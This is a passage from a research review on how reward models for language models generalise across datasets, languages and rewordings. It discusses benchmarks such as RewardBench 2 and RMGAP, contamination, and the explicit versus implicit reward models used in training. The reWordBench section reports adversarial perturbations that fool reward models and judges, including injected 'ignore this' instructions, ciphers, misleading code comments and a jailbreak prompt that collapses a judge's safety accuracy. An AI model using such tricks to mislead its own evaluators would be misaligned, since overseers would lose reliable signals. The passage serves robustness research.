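On held-out data from the training set, the explicit and implicit models were about even, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, it was ahead in more than 90%. Its average advantage there was about 3 points, and the largest was 7. In some cases, the order reversed between the two tests. When trained on Arena, the implicit version of Mistral-7B was more accurate than the explicit one on Arena itself (81.1% to 78.8%) but less accurate on average elsewhere (62.6% to 64.6%), so choosing by the usual held-out test would have meant picking the worse model for new data.

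There are exceptions among the Gemma-2B models trained on Arena, where the implicit one did about a point better on UltraFeedback and Nectar. The researchers note that Arena and Nectar are both chat datasets, and that the implicit model's performance dropped more on larger shifts, such as from HH to Nectar.

They also repeated the Reddit-to-news test, training Gemma-2B on the Reddit comparisons and testing it separately on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The explicit model again ranked the news summaries more accurately than the implicit one. It was also more accurate when they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 write new answers for GPT-4 to label. So the implicit model can be less accurate even when only part of the dataset changes.

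Lin and colleagues tested whether the three-point difference in accuracy affected a policy trained with the reward model. They trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback and then used each to improve a Gemma-2B policy on a different set of prompts. In every round, the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the researchers trained the policy on that pair with DPO. They measured success by how often a judge preferred the policy's answers to GPT-4's, with a correction for length.

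Both policies started with a win rate of 10.09%. After two rounds, the policy trained with the explicit reward model reached 13.86%, and the one trained with the implicit reward model reached 11.13%. These gains of 3.8 and 1.0 points differ by much more than one would expect from the accuracy figures. However, the result comes from one small model, and nearly all the improvement came in the first round.

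*MASPRM* (2025) also measured transfer in use, but for a model that scores intermediate steps of a solution instead of finished answers. The scores guided a group of small language-model agents in searching through possible solutions. When the scorer was trained on one dataset and used on a related one, such as a different set of maths problems, results were on average 5.8 points worse than with a scorer trained on the target dataset. The results were still 7.6 points better than when the search relied on the agents' own probabilities. The transferred scorer therefore kept about 57% of the benefit (7.6 out of 13.4), which is in the same range as many of the ratios for text preferences.

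### Reward models that take images

The same design gives a more worrying result for reward models that judge answers about pictures. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each of three datasets and tested each model on all three. Each example in the datasets has an image, a question and two answers. The datasets' makers all aimed for faithful and helpful answers, but they produced the answers and labels in different ways.

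Accuracy averaged 91.4% in distribution and 68.1% out of distribution. The out-of-distribution lead over chance was therefore about 44% of the in-distribution lead, compared with 58% for the six text transfers between the Gemma-2B models. The model trained on the POVID dataset was the extreme case, scoring 100.0% on held-out POVID pairs but 47.8%, slightly below chance, on one of its other tests.

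A perfect score on a preference dataset should probably raise suspicion. Li and colleagues found the cause by removing the images. In-distribution accuracy fell by an average of only 1.2 points when they removed the images from both training and testing, and by 2.8 points when they removed them only from testing. The datasets were supposed to test whether an answer fitted the image, but the models could apparently tell which answer people would prefer without the image.

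This was possible in POVID because its makers produced the rejected answers by inserting false details into standard answers, and the insertions often described things the question had not asked about. A model could learn that answers with irrelevant description are bad, regardless of whether the description is true. The text-only models remained very accurate after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, so the shortcut does not depend only on length.

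To see how much the shortcuts mattered on new data, the researchers split each out-of-distribution test set into the pairs that a text-only reward model ranked correctly and the pairs it got wrong. The ordinary model, which did see the images, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong, with gaps ranging from 14.2 to 57.5 points. A model that mainly used the image should not fail so consistently on the same pairs as a model that never saw it, although some gap would be expected even without shortcuts, because pairs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for a similar one.

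To address this, they gave more weight during training to the examples on which the text-only model does badly. This raised the out-of-distribution average from 68.1% to 78.5%, so much of the drop came from what training had rewarded the models for learning, rather than from an inability to judge the new data.

This study also shows a limit of the transfer ratio. When a target-trained model scores 100% because of an artefact in the dataset, the ratio counts the artefact as part of the skill that a transferred model should have.

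### From controlled tests to public benchmarks

Most people who need a reward model download one. To help them choose, *RewardBench* (2024) collected prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse response. The better response is often better for a reason that can be checked, for example because its code works and the other's has a bug.

A benchmark of this kind is meant to be out-of-distribution, but nobody can be sure that it is for a particular model. Developers combine many datasets, don't always describe them fully, and may choose the mixture because it raises the benchmark score. A high score might mean that the model generalises well, or only that it was trained on similar data. A low score is easier to interpret, because the model has failed at the task whatever it was trained on.

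Lin and colleagues ran their own reward models on RewardBench, so their results show the effect of training data directly. Their explicit Gemma-2B models trained on HH and on UltraFeedback had nearly the same average scores, 68.5% and 69.4%, but different strengths. The HH-trained model scored 74% on safety and 70% on reasoning, while the UltraFeedback-trained model scored 52% and 83%.

The Arena-trained model got 38% on safety, well below chance. The preferred response in some of those pairs is a refusal to help with a dangerous request, so the model may have learned from Arena's voters that a helpful-looking answer beats a refusal. If the version of HH that Lin and colleagues used includes conversations about harmful requests, this could partly explain why Arena transfers to HH so badly. It can't fully explain it, because HelpSteer3 also transfers badly to the helpful part of HH.

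### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the first version, and released models scored about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

The benchmark has six parts. In the factuality part, the wrong responses contain errors that are often subtle and deep in the text. In another, the prompt adds a precise constraint, such as an emoji at the end of every sentence, and only one response meets it. Three more cover maths, safety, and whether the response answers the actual question. The last part, "ties", has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", for which a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without scoring red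 much higher than green.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average in the paper's table, at 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on answering the actual question and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise constraints. This specialised model with 8 billion parameters beat much larger general-purpose models from 2025 acting as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5%).

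Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models for their benchmark paper. In one comparison, they trained two versions of the same language model, one on the Skywork mixture and the other on a mixture made for Tulu 3, a family of open language models. The Skywork version scored 93.7% on answering the actual question and 62.9% on factuality, while the Tulu version scored 71.3% and 74.3%. In maths, the choice of base model mattered more than the data. Training on both mixtures gave the best average for each base model on which the researchers tried all three options.

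### RMGAP and other recent benchmarks

Nearly every prompt in RewardBench 2 has a right answer. *RMGAP* tests whether a reward model changes its ranking when the prompt calls for a different kind of response. For each of 1,097 starting prompts, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, one to suit each response, and each new prompt got two paraphrases. Each response is therefore correct for three of the twelve prompts and wrong for the other nine.

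The best of the 24 reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, had a pairwise accuracy of 70.0%. It picked the right response out of four 49.2% of the time, and a judge with 235 billion parameters did no better, at 49.3%. Here are the scores of four models that appear on both benchmarks:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, average score | RMGAP, pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 68.0 |
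| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 70.0 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 67.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 64.7 |

The two columns are on different scales, since guessing scores about 25% on most of RewardBench 2 and 50% on the second benchmark. But the gap between the highest and lowest scores narrows from 11 points on RewardBench 2 to about five on the second, and the top two models change places. Recognising a wrong answer and recognising what a particular user wants appear to be partly separate skills.

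RMGAP also measured whether a model ranks the four responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a request. The best Skywork model did so 58% of the time, and the large judge, asked to rank all four at once, did so 16% of the time. The judge's accuracy in choosing among the four responses was almost identical to the Skywork model's, but its full ranking depended heavily on wording that shouldn't matter.

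An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family had a pairwise accuracy of 62.7% here, while the DPO-trained policy from the same family, an implicit reward model, had 55.4%. This seven-point gap matches the largest that Lin and colleagues found, but the two released models may differ in more of their training than the method.

The low scores on RMGAP may partly reflect how the benchmark was made. Language models wrote both the responses and the prompts, and the labels are based on which prompt the models wrote for which response, so nobody asked users what they preferred. The researchers inspected a random 20% of the instances by hand, but they did not check whether a reward model with a better score leads to a better policy.

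Other benchmarks use particular kinds of text that differ greatly from the short chat answers in the common training sets. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Long-form RewardBench tests whether a reward model can assess whole documents and detect an error wherever it occurs, and Personalized RewardBench tests whether it can follow one user's criteria when the responses are of similar overall quality. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers reports written by AI research assistants.

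### Contamination

A benchmark stops being a test of generalisation if its contents leak into training. This can happen directly, when its prompts appear in the training data, or more subtly, when developers try many mixtures of training data and keep the one with the highest score. In the second case, the benchmark influences the model even if the data contains none of its prompts.

Malik and colleagues found a hint of this with the original RewardBench. Scores on the old and new benchmarks were closely related for the reward models they had trained, but less so for models from other developers. They suggest that some of those other models may have become tuned to the first version. The Skywork mixture, for example, is a selection from existing preference datasets, and models trained on it score very highly on existing benchmarks.

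RewardBench 2 checked that its prompts did not overlap with twenty common tests of language models. This matters for its later claim that the benchmark predicts performance on such tests, because shared prompts would make a correlation unsurprising. The check does not show whether a reward model saw the benchmark's prompts in training, and using unpublished prompts protects against that only until the benchmark is published. The paper introducing Skywork-Reward-V2, the top model, appeared in July 2025, a month after the benchmark's paper. Its developers could therefore have used the prompts, though the timing is not evidence that they did.

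By 2026, researchers were openly using part of RewardBench 2 for development. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used 100 cases from each of five parts of the benchmark to refine the guidance it gives to language-model judges, then tested the judges on the remaining 1,263 cases. This kind of split is normal, but it makes the result an in-distribution score, which shouldn't be compared with the score of a model that had seen none of the benchmark.

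### Do the scores predict results in use?

There is good evidence that benchmark scores predict how well a reward model performs in best-of-n sampling, but poor evidence that they do so for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had a Tulu model write 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests, including maths, coding and factual questions. They then used each of 113 reward models to select one response per prompt. The quality of the selected responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

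This probably overstates how useful the benchmark is for choosing between two decent models. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, and large differences in quality are easier to predict than small ones. The researchers also deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the responses, because stronger models got too many of the 16 right for the choice among them to matter much.

For reinforcement learning they used PPO, a standard algorithm, to train the same Tulu model with 17 different reward models. It scored 54.1 on their set of tests before this training. Some representative results:

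| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 responses, but it barely improved the policy, from 54.1 to 54.5. A reward model that scored 17 points lower on the benchmark produced the best policy.

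The successful reward models all came from the same line of models as the policy and had trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Two pairs of rows in the table isolate the first factor, because only the base model differed within each pair. Replacing the Tulu base with Llama Instruct raised the benchmark score both times (from 60.0 to 69.4, and from 67.9 to 72.9), but lowered the policy's result by about three points in one case and six in the other. The policy's result fell even though both bases descend from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 model and differ only in their later training.

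Within the Tulu family, the benchmark score hardly mattered once it was above about 50%. Nine reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8% and 68.7% all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The researchers trained three others on reversed labels. These did badly on the benchmark and gave much worse policies or no meaningful improvement, except that one with a benchmark score of 42.0% still brought the policy to 56.4. So the benchmark can identify a very bad reward model.

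Without those three, the correlation between the benchmark score and the result of PPO across the remaining 14 is about −0.7, compared with about +0.7 for best-of-16. The negative correlation comes mostly from the reward models with a different base or different prompts, and 14 is a small number. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also reported that, among the top models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues saw the same mismatch with other benchmarks, so it isn't specific to theirs.

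They don't establish why a shared base helps. They found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model or its relatives, whichever preference data they were trained on. This could be part of the reason, although scoring the policy's style slightly higher doesn't obviously make a reward model better for training it. The evidence that a shared base helps also comes from one policy and only three reward models with a different base. They advise developers who want to use PPO to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself, which still seems sensible.

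## Changing the prompt, the response or the language one at a time

Two public datasets usually differ in too many ways to show which difference makes a reward model less accurate. A cleaner method is to alter one part of a single test set and keep the original labels. Researchers have translated the text, reworded it, added typing errors and inserted random words. They have to assume that the better answer stays better, which is safer for some alterations than for others.

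### Translated posts and translated summaries

LeVine and colleagues tested one released reward model from OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chat assistant. Its base was DeBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, and its training data included the Reddit summary comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues. The researchers took pairs from that dataset and used machine translation to put the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German. These are the averages over the three languages:

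| Post | Summaries | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.53% |
| Translated | English | 70.29% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% | 20.03% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44% | 19.8% |

Translating the posts lowered the reward model's accuracy by 2.0 percentage points, translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6, and translating both lowered it by 7.9. The results were nearly the same across the three languages. With translated summaries, accuracy ranged from 65.2% for German to 66.4% for Spanish. The model's margin over chance was 91% of its original size when only the posts were translated and 70% when only the summaries were.

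Accuracy was slightly lower when the post and summary were both in French (64.5%) than when the summary was in French and the post in English (65.5%). The same was true of German and Spanish, so the mismatch between languages does not seem to be the problem.

Perhaps more surprisingly, accuracy held up well even though the human comparisons were in English. LeVine and colleagues suggest that pretraining on many languages gave the model similar internal representations for a sentence and its translation. Training on English preferences would then mostly teach it to turn those shared representations into scores. They did not test this conjecture.

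The design may explain some of the difference between posts and summaries. Both summaries in a pair share the same post, so if translating the post lowers both scores by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. A bad translation of one summary affects only that summary's score, so it can change the ranking.

Translation can also remove the differences that labelers noticed. A labeler may have preferred a summary because its English was smoother, but after machine translation both summaries may read equally stiffly. The researchers kept the English labels, so some of the 6.6 points could come from pairs that no longer have a clear winner.

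### Random words and misplaced confidence

Translation doesn't let researchers control the size of the shift, so LeVine and colleagues also altered the English text word by word. With a chosen probability for each word, they deleted it, replaced it with a random word or inserted a random word. At 25%, a question about whether a relationship can be fixed contains the words "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid". At 75%, the text makes very little sense. They repeated each test with ten different sets of random changes.

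Accuracy fell as they altered more words, and again it fell further when the altered words were in the summaries. The model's confidence changed less predictably. With a few random words in the summaries, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. As the number of random words increased, confidence dropped too and eventually caught up with the fall in accuracy. The model was better calibrated on the most garbled summaries than on the original English.

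That last result is less reassuring than it seems, because if both summaries are nonsense, there may be no right answer, and a model that gives each a 50% chance is well calibrated almost by default. LeVine and colleagues say it is unclear whether the labels are still valid at this point, and they don't claim that the random words resemble any real shift.

The overconfidence on slightly altered summaries matters more, because the model was also overconfident on translated summaries, which behaved roughly like summaries with about 15% of their words altered. Adding the calibration error in the table to the accuracy gives a rough estimate of the model's average confidence, assuming it was overconfident at every level of confidence. The estimate is about 87% on the English pairs and 86% on the pairs with translated summaries, so confidence fell by one point while accuracy fell by 6.6. With translated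 posts, the estimate is 81%. The lower calibration error in that row would then come from a drop in confidence, which brought it closer to the model's accuracy.

Even when a post consisted entirely of random words, accuracy and confidence fell less than the researchers expected, and they conclude that reward models are relatively insensitive to unfamiliar prompts. The result could also mean that this reward model barely used the posts. Some summaries look good because they are fluent or detailed, and a model that scores those qualities will rank many pairs correctly without using the post. It would do much worse on a fluent summary of the wrong post.

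### Using the scores to detect unfamiliar text

If a reward model can't be accurate everywhere, a warning that it has left familiar ground would still be useful. Leike and colleagues had suggested handing unfamiliar inputs to a human. LeVine and colleagues tried to identify such inputs from the reward model's two scores alone, using a measure called the energy score:

S = −log(e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B))

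The energy score comes from image and text classifiers, whose outputs tend to be large for inputs that resemble the training examples of some class. A high energy score therefore suggests that an input resembles none of the training examples. The method requires neither the reward model's internals nor its training data, so it works even when a company provides only the model's scores.

The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered pair gets a higher energy score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUROC was 63.1% for translated posts, 72.8% for translated summaries and 77.1% when both were translated. Detection improved as the researchers added more random words.

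The energy score had only modest success. At a threshold that classified 95% of one kind of pair correctly, it misclassified 60% to 72% of the other kind. A simple program that recognises French would do far better on this test, but it couldn't detect unfamiliar text in English. The energy score did beat the more obvious method of looking for low confidence, which is unsurprising because the model remained confident on translated summaries.

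There is also reason to doubt that the method suits reward models. The energy score depends on the absolute level of the rewards, which preference training leaves undetermined. For example, if two summaries receive rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, their energy score is −1.57. Adding 5 to both rewards changes the energy score to −6.57 but leaves the training loss the same. Two poor summaries of an ordinary post should also both receive low rewards, which makes them look unfamiliar.

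### Rewording the answers

Changes much smaller than translation, such as rewording an answer, can also mislead a reward model. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared explicit and implicit reward models on answers that were reworded but kept their meaning.

They began with an artificial case in which each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the language model agreed with it. The four preferred responses all expressed agreement, for example "In my view, the answer is yes", and the four rejected ones expressed disagreement, for example "My judgement: no". After training, the researchers tested the models on new wordings, such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope".

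Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On the new wordings, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored only about 2%. A model that did not recognise the new wordings would have scored around 50%, so the implicit models had learned something that made them prefer disagreement when it was worded differently.

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained both kinds of model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then had GPT-4.1 reword the responses in the test set, using as few of the original words as possible, or translate them into French or Spanish. The prompts stayed in English. A manual check of 40 reworded responses found that 39 had kept their meaning. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct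 and incorrect solutions to maths problems. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent:

| Test set | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on maths | Implicit, trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
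| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes in wording. In the chat experiment, the explicit models were more accurate on all three altered versions of UltraFeedback, but they were already 10.6 points ahead on the unaltered version. Rewording left this lead almost unchanged, at 10.8 points, while translation reduced it to 2.9 points in French and 5.0 in Spanish. Translation into French lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 10.7 points and the implicit models' by only 3.0.

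The researchers answer that new test responses always use somewhat different words from the training responses, so a model that relies on exact wording will already do badly on the ordinary test set. This seems plausible, but the explicit models lose more on the translated test sets, so most of the evidence for the researchers' explanation comes from the artificial case and the theory.

### Why exact wording affects the implicit score

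An implicit reward model is also a policy. One popular explanation for the weakness of these models is that learning to score correct answers highly might therefore require learning to write them, which is often harder than recognising them.

Razin and colleagues show that this explanation doesn't work. The implicit reward measures how much more probable a response has become, so a correct answer can score well and still be extremely improbable. A model can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin of δ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of e^(δ/β), which is about 2.7 when δ equals β. In that case, a model that started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct answer could learn to recognise correct answers perfectly while its chance of writing one stayed below three in a trillion.

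They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit models distinguished correct from incorrect routes in 99.3% of new cases, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models, but never wrote a correct route themselves.

The researchers' own explanation is about how one training example affects the score of a different response. A language model turns text into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, which captures much of the text's meaning. An explicit reward model computes its score from the representation h of the prompt and response together. If training changes only the final scoring layer, one step on a preference pair changes the score of some other response y′ to a prompt x′ by approximately

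Δr(x′, y′) = η g · ⟨h(x′, y′), h(x, winner) − h(x, loser)⟩

Here η is the size of the training step, and g is a positive number that is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two representations point in similar directions. The new response's reward therefore rises if its representation is more like the winner's than the loser's. Its wording matters only through the representation, so training on "yes" can also raise the reward for "absolutely".

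For an implicit reward model, the corresponding formula compares the two responses token by token, with a separate coefficient for each comparison. The coefficient is positive when the two tokens are the same, but it can be negative when they differ, especially if either token would have been likely in the other's place. This happens because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. Making "yes" more probable therefore takes probability away from alternatives such as "absolutely", and training against "no" gives some probability to "nope". That would explain why the implicit models ranked the reworded responses backwards.

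Razin and colleagues also prove an extreme version of the result for single-token responses, again with fixed hidden representations. Training then changes only the output weights of tokens that appear in the training pairs. Two tokens that never appear in those pairs start with equal implicit rewards and stay equal throughout training, so accuracy on them remains at 50%. An explicit reward model in the same setting can rank them correctly if the hidden representations are good enough.

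The proof doesn't directly cover the models in the table, because real responses have many tokens and real training also changes the hidden representations. But the researchers ruled out two other possible causes. The implicit models still did worse on reworded answers when their reward left out the reference model. The explicit models still did better when they used the average representation of all the tokens in a response instead of only the last token's. A third kind of reward model, which scores an answer by the probability that the language model responds "Yes" when prompted to say whether the answer is good, was also more robust to rewording than the implicit models.

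### Two different results on new domains

The lower half of the table seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who found explicit models ahead in more than 90% of their comparisons on other datasets. When Razin and colleagues moved from chat to maths and code, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better.

The two teams mean different things by a new dataset. Most of Lin and colleagues' datasets contain general questions and conversational answers, so moving between them changes the style and wording of the answers more than the kind of task. By the other team's account, explicit models should do better with this kind of change. Moving from chat to Python code changes the task itself, and similar hidden representations may then be a less useful guide.

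The training also differed. Lin and colleagues used at least ten times as many pairs, and their two kinds of model did about equally well on held-out data. The other team made five passes through 2,000 pairs. Its models ranked more than 99% of those pairs correctly, but the implicit ones were already far behind on the ordinary test set. It isn't clear that they would behave the same way on maths and code after training on a larger dataset.

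The evidence from maths is also weaker than it looks. In the chat experiment, the implicit models were 22 points ahead on RewardBench maths but level on RewardMATH. RewardBench's maths pairs have a known flaw. The correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could score very well or very badly by preferring one layout. This could also explain why, after training on maths, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%.

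Four of the five apparent cases of a new domain in the maths experiment use the same UltraFeedback answers, three of them in altered form. Both kinds of model scored below 50% on all four, so it hardly matters which was ahead. In the fifth case, code, the implicit models did better after training on either dataset, by 7.6 and 13.6 points. That is a real difference, but each test set contains only 200 pairs, which gives a single accuracy a standard error of about three points. Averaging over six models doesn't remove this uncertainty because all six were tested on the same pairs.

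The results are therefore compatible. Explicit models seem better when familiar kinds of answer are worded differently, and implicit models may be better at judging code after training on something else. Confirming this would require running the same trained models on both teams' test sets.

### Small changes to a public benchmark

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), which reported the flaw in the maths pairs, studied more broadly how released reward models respond to changes that shouldn't affect their rankings. It applied 28 such changes to RewardBench and tested ten of the models that scored highest on the original. Seven give each response a score, and the other three are language models that read both responses and choose one.

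This table gives the accuracy of four of the models, in per cent, before and after seven of the changes. The last column is for one of the language-model judges. The starting figures vary because some changes apply to only part of the benchmark.

| Change | What it alters | Skywork-Reward 8B | URM 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one word | Prompt and responses | 91 → 89 | 85 → 85 | 88 → 86 | 92 → 90 |
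| Paraphrase | Prompt and responses | 91 → 75 | 85 → 73 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Swap in look-alike letters | Prompt and responses | 90 → 59 | 84 → 60 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Encode in a simple cipher | Prompt | 91 → 66 | 87 → 65 | 92 → 68 | 95 → 86 |
| Add text with an instruction to ignore it | Prompt | 91 → 82 | 87 → 44 | 92 → 83 | 95 → 81 |
| Swap the layout of maths answers | Responses | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
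| Add misleading comments to code | Responses | 93 → 22 | 86 → 15 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |

Paraphrasing lowered these models' accuracy by between 8 and 16 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers made only small manual checks of their meaning, so in a few pairs the originally preferred response may no longer be the better one. Replacing Latin letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "е", avoids this problem because a human reader would notice no change. Accuracy still fell to between 53% and 60%, probably because the model receives quite different tokens.

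The changes to code show that a reward model can stay accurate on odd text and still be misled by a cue. When the researchers added the comment "bad" to every line of both programs, the accuracy of these four models barely fell or rose. When they added "bad" to the correct program and "good" to the faulty one, three of the four were less accurate than random guessing. The comments don't affect what a program does, although a reader might reasonably take them as a warning.

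The layout results vary more, from a loss of 22 points for the smaller Skywork model to a gain of one point for InternLM2. Liu and colleagues also report in their survey that reward models for reasoning can become less accurate when a solution's format, subject or difficulty changes.

Wu and colleagues suspect that overfitting to RewardBench is part of the cause. But a reward model they trained themselves on HelpSteer2, a dataset of general conversations, was fragile too. On the easier chat questions, paraphrasing lowered its accuracy by 5.0 points, and the average loss over all the changes was 15.3 points. So reward models seem to be fragile even without tuning to the benchmark, though paraphrasing reduced this model's accuracy less than that of the leading models.

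Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score is also harder if small changes alter the models' ranking. Of the seven models that return scores, the most accurate on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same tests to compare training methods for reward models based on Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

### Using a reward model in another language

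A reward model that loses accuracy in another language may still be good enough to improve a policy in that language. This would be useful because human comparisons are expensive and most are in English.

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested this by training reward models in one language and using them to improve a policy that wrote in another. Unlike LeVine and colleagues, they didn't have to translate the test material. For summarisation, they had documents and human ratings in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For conversation, they had ranked replies in English, Spanish and Russian. They first trained the policy on examples of the task in its own language, then applied either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

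They measured the win rate of the improved policy against the version that had learned only from examples, so 50% would mean no improvement. Native or advanced speakers judged some of the language pairs and preferred the improved policy in up to about 70% of cases. For summarisation, best-of-n had an average win rate of 58.8% across all 30 pairs of different languages, with Google's language model PaLM 2 as the judge. Training a new reward model on data translated into the target language did slightly worse, at 57.5%.

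In some cases, a reward model trained in another language even produced a better policy than one trained in the policy's own language. The researchers suggest that a reward model can learn to give higher scores to particular words that happened to go with good ratings. A policy writing in the same language can exploit this by using those words, but a policy writing in another language rarely produces them. As evidence, they predicted each reward model's scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65% of the variation when the reward model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another. This difference fits their explanation but is too small to be convincing.

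Most of the reward models beat simple baselines in other languages by only a modest amount, and the ones for conversation sometimes did worse than a rule based on length. They agreed with that rule on 72.6% of pairs, compared with the 56.6% expected from two unrelated judges of the same accuracy. Length carries over to any language, so it may explain some of the success across languages. Labelers also disagreed a lot on these tasks, which limits how accurate any reward model could appear.

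A reward model's accuracy also barely predicted how much it improved the policy. For each target language, Wu and colleagues ranked the summarisation reward models on both measures, and the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.1. The Vietnamese reward model was about as accurate as always guessing the most common rating, yet it improved policies in several languages. Language similarity and the amount of training data did not predict which language pairs would work, although English was usually a good choice for the reward model.

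All of these languages have plenty of text for pretraining, and summaries and everyday conversations are fairly similar across cultures. The researchers expect worse results where the right answer depends on local customs.

### Do responses matter more than prompts?

LeVine and colleagues found that changing the responses hurt a reward model's performance more than changing the prompts. The Reddit-to-news test seems to show the same pattern, since the model that wrote the summaries mattered more than the source of the articles. But both results concern summaries, where fluency and coverage are visible in the response itself.

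The other studies don't offer a straightforward check. Razin and colleagues changed only the responses. Reusing a reward model in another language changes the prompt and the response together, as do most of the everyday changes in *reWordBench*.

Still, some changes to the prompt alone greatly reduced accuracy. The table shows that, for three of the four models, encoding the prompt in a cipher reduced accuracy more than paraphrasing both the prompt and the responses. For another model, GRM-Llama3-8B, accuracy fell from 92% to 28%. A prompt designed to make chatbots abandon their rules reduced one 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 91% to 8% on safety questions, where the better response is a refusal.

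A model that can't decode a cipher can't read the user's request, so a cipher is not comparable to a translation. The drop does show that these models normally use the prompt, which the random-word test left in doubt for the summary model. The prompt matters more on RewardBench because the same refusal is right for a dangerous request and wrong for a harmless one. A change that hides or disguises the request can therefore reverse the ranking.

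Responses therefore seem to matter more than prompts when the prompt stays understandable and one response is better for almost any version of it. This is unlikely to hold for a test such as *RMGAP*, where the prompt determines which of four good answers is correct. To compare the two effects directly, researchers could paraphrase only the prompts in one copy of a benchmark and only the responses in another. The results on translated summaries come closest to this, but they cover only one reward model and one task.

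## From easy tasks to hard ones, and tests for the wrong criterion

After translating or rewording a test set, researchers can still check a reward model against the original labels. For some tasks, nobody can supply reliable labels. Most people can judge a grocery list for a healthy meal, but very few could judge a long proof in an unfamiliar field. A developer might train a reward model on cases people can judge and hope that it also correctly ranks the cases they can't. If it doesn't, the failure will be hard to notice because there are no reliable labels to check the model against.

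A reward model can fail by learning the wrong criterion. In ordinary data, the response that best follows an instruction is usually also accurate, polite and typical of what a competent person would write. A model that rewards any of these properties will do well on most tests, and its mistake will show only where the properties favour different responses.

### The GENIES shifts and their measure

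Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, studied both problems with stand-ins, "hard" cases that people can still label. They compared the approach to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. If a reward model trained on simple maths can judge university maths, that is some evidence that it could judge even harder problems.

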